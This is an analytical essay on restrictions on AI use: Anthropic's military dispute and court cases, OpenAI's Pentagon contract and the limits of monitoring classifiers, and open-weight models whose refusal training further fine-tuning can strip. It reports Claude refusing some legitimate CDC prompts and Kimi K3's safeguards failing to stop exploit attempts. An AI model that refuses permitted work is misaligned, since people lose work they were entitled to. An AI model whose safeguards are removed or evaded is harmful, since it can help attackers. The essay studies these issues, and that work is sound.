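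In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. So a promise to obey the law would not remove his concern.

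The department held that the government decides how to fight within the law, and that a supplier can't have a veto. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but demanded that it accept the new term by 27 February. The department also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to press reports summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

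The department has a serious case even if it never planned to do either forbidden thing. A commander who depends on a model needs to know that it will work, and the supplier may interpret a phrase such as "mass surveillance" differently from the commander. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. The statement comes from a conservative think tank that supported the government in court. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

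Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply-chain risk", a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, though the government later conceded that this order had no basis in statute.

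### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the same day. It published parts of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), along with three "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit. Two of these match Anthropic's restrictions.

The contract permits "all lawful purposes", the principle Anthropic had rejected, but adds limits. The department may not use the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The published clause therefore doesn't prohibit that use where none of these requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood when it was signed, so that later changes won't weaken the limits.

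The first version of the agreement ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March the parties added that the department may not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. The department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

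OpenAI mainly argued that its limits were more enforceable than Anthropic's. It would run the model only in the cloud, keep control of the safeguards, and involve engineers with security clearances. It said this arrangement would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", partly by running and updating classifiers. It also said fully autonomous weapons would require putting models on edge devices, meaning hardware such as a drone that runs the model onboard, and that it would not do this.

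In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the reported safeguards "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just won the work his company was losing, but the published terms do give some reason to doubt the safeguards. Keeping the model off a drone prevents one kind of autonomous weapon, but a cloud model could still choose targets that another program then sends to the drone. OpenAI's criticism of its rivals is also partly justified, because the court record confirms that Anthropic had relied on a contract it couldn't enforce technically.

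### Two court rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the first designation. The law behind it concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no reason to suspect that Anthropic would. She also held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for publicly criticising it.

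In the case, the government first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. After Anthropic submitted evidence that it lacked the access to do this, the government argued instead that the company might train unwanted behaviour into the next version of Claude.

That second argument succeeded in the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one, under a broader 2018 law. Anthropic had pointed out that it had no "kill switch", but the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. The department would need those new versions, the judges reasoned, because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". They accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that its motives didn't matter under this law. They also found that the department had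 excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. A company that openly enforces its contract doesn't fit that description. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the department's demands and risking the label.

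If a supplier's ability to shape its model counts as a security risk, as the majority's reasoning implies, building restrictions into the model could strengthen the case for excluding it. A customer can break a restriction in a contract, while refusal training might actually stop the forbidden use. Amodei thought Claude too unreliable to control weapons, but Judge Gregory Katsas treated the same weakness as a reason to defer to the department. He said at the hearing in May that the model was "still unpredictable", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

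On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The department's chief technology officer said in September that it had already moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and expected to move the rest by the end of that month (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

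European providers couldn't rely on Article 5 in a similar dispute, because the AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Constantin points out that a provider refusing a military use would have only its contract to invoke.

### What code could verify on a classified network

A program can check some facts even on a secret network. It can confirm which version of a model is running by comparing the file's hash with an approved one. It can require every application to identify itself with a digital credential and refuse those that control weapons. It can also keep a record of requests that is hard to alter undetected. These measures don't show what people do with an answer after an approved application receives it.

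An analyst might upload 50,000 phone-location records and ask which phones regularly appear together. A classifier could detect American phone numbers and flag the request, but it couldn't determine whether a court had approved the search, whether the government had bought the data from a company, or whether the phones belonged to Americans. The contract prohibits intentional surveillance of Americans, and the classifier couldn't determine the analyst's intention from the file either.

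For weapons, software could withhold a target from the next system until an officer approved it with a personal key. The log would prove that somebody had used the key, but not that they had thought about the decision. If it showed that one officer had approved 300 targets in an hour, an average of 12 seconds each, an investigator would have good reason to ask whether a human was really in control.

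Somebody with the right clearance would have to read these logs and compare them with warrants and military orders. OpenAI's cleared staff may see the model's traffic, but nothing in the published terms gives them access to the warrants and orders or provides for an outside auditor. An inspector from another part of government could have wider access, but the public would have to trust that inspector because the evidence would stay secret.

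Mistaken blocks are also more dangerous in military use than in an office. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix the problem. A military unit might not have time for that, so the department has a legitimate reason to want few automatic blocks. A classifier that only alerts a reviewer would avoid the delay, but the forbidden use could be over before anyone read the alert.

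OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if it discovered a breach. But a presidential memo in June barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model the military depends on without the government's prior approval. Depending on how officials apply the memo, OpenAI might need the government's permission to tighten a classifier or cut off access, even if the government had broken the agreement.

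## Models whose weights anyone can download

Anthropic could not see the Defense Department's prompts or switch off the models on the department's systems. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, is in the same position with everyone who downloads them, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without contacting its developer. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, publishes the weights of its Kimi language models, and Black Forest Labs publishes those of several of its FLUX image models.

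### What works without a server

A hosted classifier works because every request has to pass through the company's server. On a user's own computer, a filter is a separate program that the user can leave out. *FLUX.2 dev*, Black Forest Labs' description of one of its models, mentions filters for sexual and copyright-infringing content, but the model can produce pictures without them. The company also can't close the account of someone who misuses the model or fix copies that people already have, just as film studios couldn't change the DVDs they had sold.

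Refusal training is part of the weights, so it reaches users who download the model. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that further training can consistently undo such safeguards, usually with a small fraction of the effort that went into the model. This is probably because refusal training changes when a model uses its knowledge but doesn't erase that knowledge. Klyman notes that the risks Meta trained Llama 2 to avoid closely match the bans in its licence. If someone removes the refusals, only the licence and the law still restrict how they use the model.

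Some open models barely refuse in the first place. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that when American and British government testers asked Kimi K3 to develop exploits and attack a simulated company network, its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

### Two licences

Moonshot and Black Forest Labs take very different approaches in their licences. The table compares Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, with Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1*:

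| | Kimi K3 | FLUX |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Anything illegal | Anything illegal, plus military use, surveillance and biometric processing |
| Intimate images made without consent | Not mentioned | Forbidden by name |
| Checks on output | None required | Filters, or a review before anyone shares the output |
| Removing safeguards | Not mentioned | Forbidden |
| Commercial use | Allowed, with conditions for large companies | Needs a different licence |

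Black Forest Labs asks users to promise to filter or review the model's output themselves. Its *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* put the same duty on paying customers. A design agency has good reason to keep that promise, but a man making nude pictures of a former girlfriend doesn't. If he breaks the FLUX licence, it ends automatically, but the model files on his computer keep working. Black Forest Labs says it may approach known deployers at random to verify that they are complying. It can't do this with people it doesn't know about, who probably include most of those making abusive pictures.

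Moonshot's conditions are easier to enforce because they mostly concern things that are hard to hide. Very large products that use Kimi K3 must display its name. If a company sells access to language models and its group takes in more than $20 million in a year, it must sign a separate agreement before using Kimi K3 commercially. Moonshot could use those agreements to require classifiers at the biggest hosting companies, but the licence does not commit it to doing so.

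### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material at all. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and Oxford, tested this by training language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some models on the whole collection and others on a version without biology documents that might help someone make a weapon.

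The filter first searched each document for terms such as "pathogen" and passed any with at least two of them to a classifier, which judged what the document was about. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main collection. That removed a lot of harmless text. In the last phase of training, where the researchers tried both versions, the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents that the word search had flagged.

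The filtered models did no better than guessing on one test of the missing knowledge, and their general abilities didn't measurably decline. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added afterwards. Further training on harmless encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a competing safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects.

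These results come from models with 6.9 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. A larger model might be better at inferring what was filtered from its training data. The tests also used factual questions, which are only a proxy for the ability to make a weapon. The filtered models still answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can already find the right passage may not gain much from the model.

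Filtering also takes the knowledge away from lawful users. One test question is about which virus is good at carrying genes into cells, which a gene therapist might well want to know. The researchers checked that the models could still answer high-school and college biology questions, but they left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlapped too much with the removed material. The study therefore doesn't show how much a virologist would lose.

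Anthropic can give a verified laboratory a less restricted model, but everyone who downloads an open model gets the same file. A laboratory could supply its own papers in the prompt, but an attacker could too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data may suit hosted models better in this respect, because a provider could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive research only for users it trusts.

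### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried a version of this to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in early November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The company had found that the model got better at attacking software as training progressed. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), it traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises in a later stage. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. Moonshot said it didn't want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026).

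Moonshot measured the effect with recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to write a working attack. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
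| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Two things probably explain why they did so much less than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. First, Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on Kimi K3, which had already learned whatever was in its original training data. Second, hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which the company wanted to keep, whereas a fact about a virus is easier to leave out without harming anything else.

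Moonshot met its own goal, since its model scored below DeepSeek's and, by Moonshot's account, below the best closed models. But a publicly downloadable model that solves four out of five of these tasks is still a powerful tool for an attacker.

Defenders also lose some of that power. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old programs that nobody else looks at. If its work resembled the test, a team using K3.1 Pro to check whether a flaw is exploitable would fail about twice as often as it would with the uncut version.

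### Downloadable deepfake models

Users can add capabilities to open image models themselves. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study by Oxford researchers, counted variants of these models that people had adapted to depict a particular person. Most variants are small add-on files, and making one takes a few photographs and a good home computer.

On Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, the researchers found 34,439 variants tagged "Celebrity". Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Some of the people depicted weren't famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. In a closer study of two model families, the researchers identified by hand 2,083 deepfake variants, 96 percent of which depicted women.

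The researchers didn't generate any pictures, for ethical reasons, so the study can't show how many people used the variants for sexual images. About 15 percent of the celebrity variants had the tag "sexy", but creators who wanted to stay within the site's rules had reason to leave such words out.

Those rules seem to make a difference. Hugging Face, a larger site for models of every kind, banned content published without the consent of the people it shows. About 4 percent of the variants the researchers examined there were deepfakes, compared with 18 percent on Civitai. Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people but didn't clearly ban models that could make them, so an uploader could comply by choosing modest sample images. The two sites also attract different users, which may explain part of the gap. But Civitai enforced its ban on realistic depictions of children, and the researchers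 found no variants made to produce them.

In May 2025, the month the study appeared, Civitai banned all models of real people under pressure from its card payment processors. Users then copied thousands of the removed models to Hugging Face. A site can make a model harder to find and stop its creator from earning money there, but it can't delete copies held elsewhere. The EU's ban on intimate deepfakes makes allowance for this limit in open-source releases.

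### How far open models trail

If open models matched hosted ones in everything, anyone Claude refused could use one of them instead. The current gap varies a lot by task. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2 percent. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that it also ranked above GPT-6 Astra on a broad index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

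The gap is much larger on other tests. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean programming forum, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 39.4 on very hard academic questions, against 65.8 for closed models, and 31.5 on rebuilding whole programs, against 65.0. In the government tests, the older Kimi K3 completed on average 17 of the 32 steps needed to take over the simulated network, while the best American models reached 28.5.

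In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open models usually trail closed ones by six to twelve months. Moonshot said in October that closed models more than three months old were still ahead of K3.1 Pro, which implies a lag of more than three months but gives no upper limit.

Running the largest open models at home isn't practical for most people. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. They would fill the memory of about 65 graphics cards of the kind hobbyists use to adapt image models. But renting access is cheap. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens sent to K3.1 Pro and $10 per million tokens it generates, so a job with ten million tokens in and one million out costs $30.

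Soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3, seven companies were offering access to it through the marketplace OpenRouter. Most users of a very large open model therefore still send their requests to a server whose owner could run classifiers on them and close accounts. But a user who dislikes one company's checks can try another company, and a well-funded group can rent the hardware and run the model itself.

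### Whether hosted restrictions still matter

Restricting Grok can prevent a lot of abuse, even though people can download other models that make deepfakes. Deepfakes seem to be the strongest case for the claim that open models make restrictions on hosted ones pointless, because open image models are already good enough and run on a home computer. But people had been able to download deepfake models for three years before Grok's users flooded X with sexualised pictures, and many of those users had apparently never bothered to install one.

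For hacking, the claim is right about anything open models already do well. If a criminal can get the same exploit from K3.1 Pro for a few dollars, blocking it on Claude mostly inconveniences security staff. Anthropic partly accepts this, since it wants Fable 5 to find the flaws that other widely available models can find. Its restrictions make more sense for abilities that open models lack, where they give defenders some months to repair their software before an open model catches up.

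For biological weapons, where a delay is worth less, restrictions on hosted models are useful as long as no open model offers the same help. Once one does, sending virologists to a weaker model would hinder their work just as much and protect the public far less. How long Anthropic's biology classifiers remain worthwhile therefore depends partly on what companies such as Moonshot leave out of their training data.

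Open release also has benefits that a hosted service can't easily match. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone. A teacher in Shanghai can use one, and so can a researcher whose account a provider has closed. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026, users of open models kept their access, because no company or government could switch off their copies. Outside scientists can also study the internals of open models and retrain them, and O'Brien and colleagues released their models for this purpose.

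Since a developer can't withdraw weights once they are published, it has to find serious dangers beforehand. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service for about 12 days before publishing the weights. During that time, it could still have blocked a user or decided not to publish. A longer interval would give government testers and independent researchers time to examine the model, and would only slightly inconvenience the people waiting to download it.
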